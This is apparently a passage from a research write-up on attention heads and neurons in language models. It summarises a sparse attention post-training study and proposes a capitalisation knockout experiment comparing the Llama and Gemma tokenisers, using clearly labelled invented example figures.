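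### The same architecture with different training

A gap in the number of heads does not have to come from architecture at all. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training two finished models with a penalty on attention. They added a switch to every connection between two tokens in every head, and trained the model to minimise

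$$\sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{open connections in layer } l\,] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is slightly above the original loss. In GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.48 before training and the target was 3.50. The model ended up with 0.22% of its connections open. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with an original loss of 2.25.

The team then counted how many heads each model needed to reproduce 90% of its preference for the right answer. On a task that requires repeating a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the retrained model needed 9. On four other tests, two in each model, the original versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the retrained ones. The architecture was the same apart from the switches, so a fourfold difference in heads between Llama and Qwen could come from training alone.

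The experiment does not show what now does the work of the missing heads. The remaining heads may do it with less duplication, or neurons may have taken over part of it. Draye and colleagues did not count neurons. Finding the neurons for one function before and after the retraining would distinguish the two explanations. Comparison with a third model, given the same extra training without the penalty, would show how much of the change the penalty caused.

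### A capitalisation test on two models

The TokSuite models with the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 tokenisers make a good pair for a first test. They differ in their tokeniser and the size of their vocabulary, and they saw similar amounts of text in training, 452 and 471 gigabytes. Consider these two prompts:

- *They wrote to the Zoning* (next word: *Board*)
- *They wrote to the zoning* (next word: *board*)

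Only the capital on the last word indicates the right choice. If *Zoning* is one token, a neuron at that position can detect the capital from the token itself. If the tokeniser splits the word into *Zon* or *zon* followed by *ing*, the last token is the same in both prompts, so an attention head has to get the information about the capital from the previous token.

The team would search the vocabularies for two groups of words. Control words are single tokens in both models, with or without the capital. Test words are single tokens in Gemma, but Llama's tokeniser splits them and leaves the same ending in both spellings. Both intact models should make the right choice by similar margins.

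For each prompt pair, the team measures how much the margin of *Board* over *board* changes with the capital. It then removes the five most important heads, the most important neurons at the last token, and both sets together, with random sets from the same layers as controls. Suppose removing the heads reduces the change in margin by the following invented amounts.

| Model | Control words | Test words | Difference |
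|---|---|---|---|
| Llama tokeniser | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemma tokeniser | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The tokeniser would then account for about $2.2 - 0.2 = 2.0$ units of dependence on those five heads. Subtracting the control words removes any general difference in how much the two models rely on heads. A result near zero would suggest that many heads share the job. The model with Llama's tokeniser would still need heads, because nothing else in the architecture can bring the capital to the last token.

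Knocking out the neurons would test whether the rest of the function stays the same. If the heads only deliver the capital and neurons then act on it, this knockout should do similar damage in both models. For the split words, knocking out heads and neurons together should then do less damage than the sum of the separate knockouts, because the neurons depend on what the heads deliver.

One model per tokeniser is not enough to rule out chance. Each TokSuite model took three to five days to train on a machine with eight H100 processors. Training four more seeds for each tokeniser would therefore take 24 to 40 days on one such machine.
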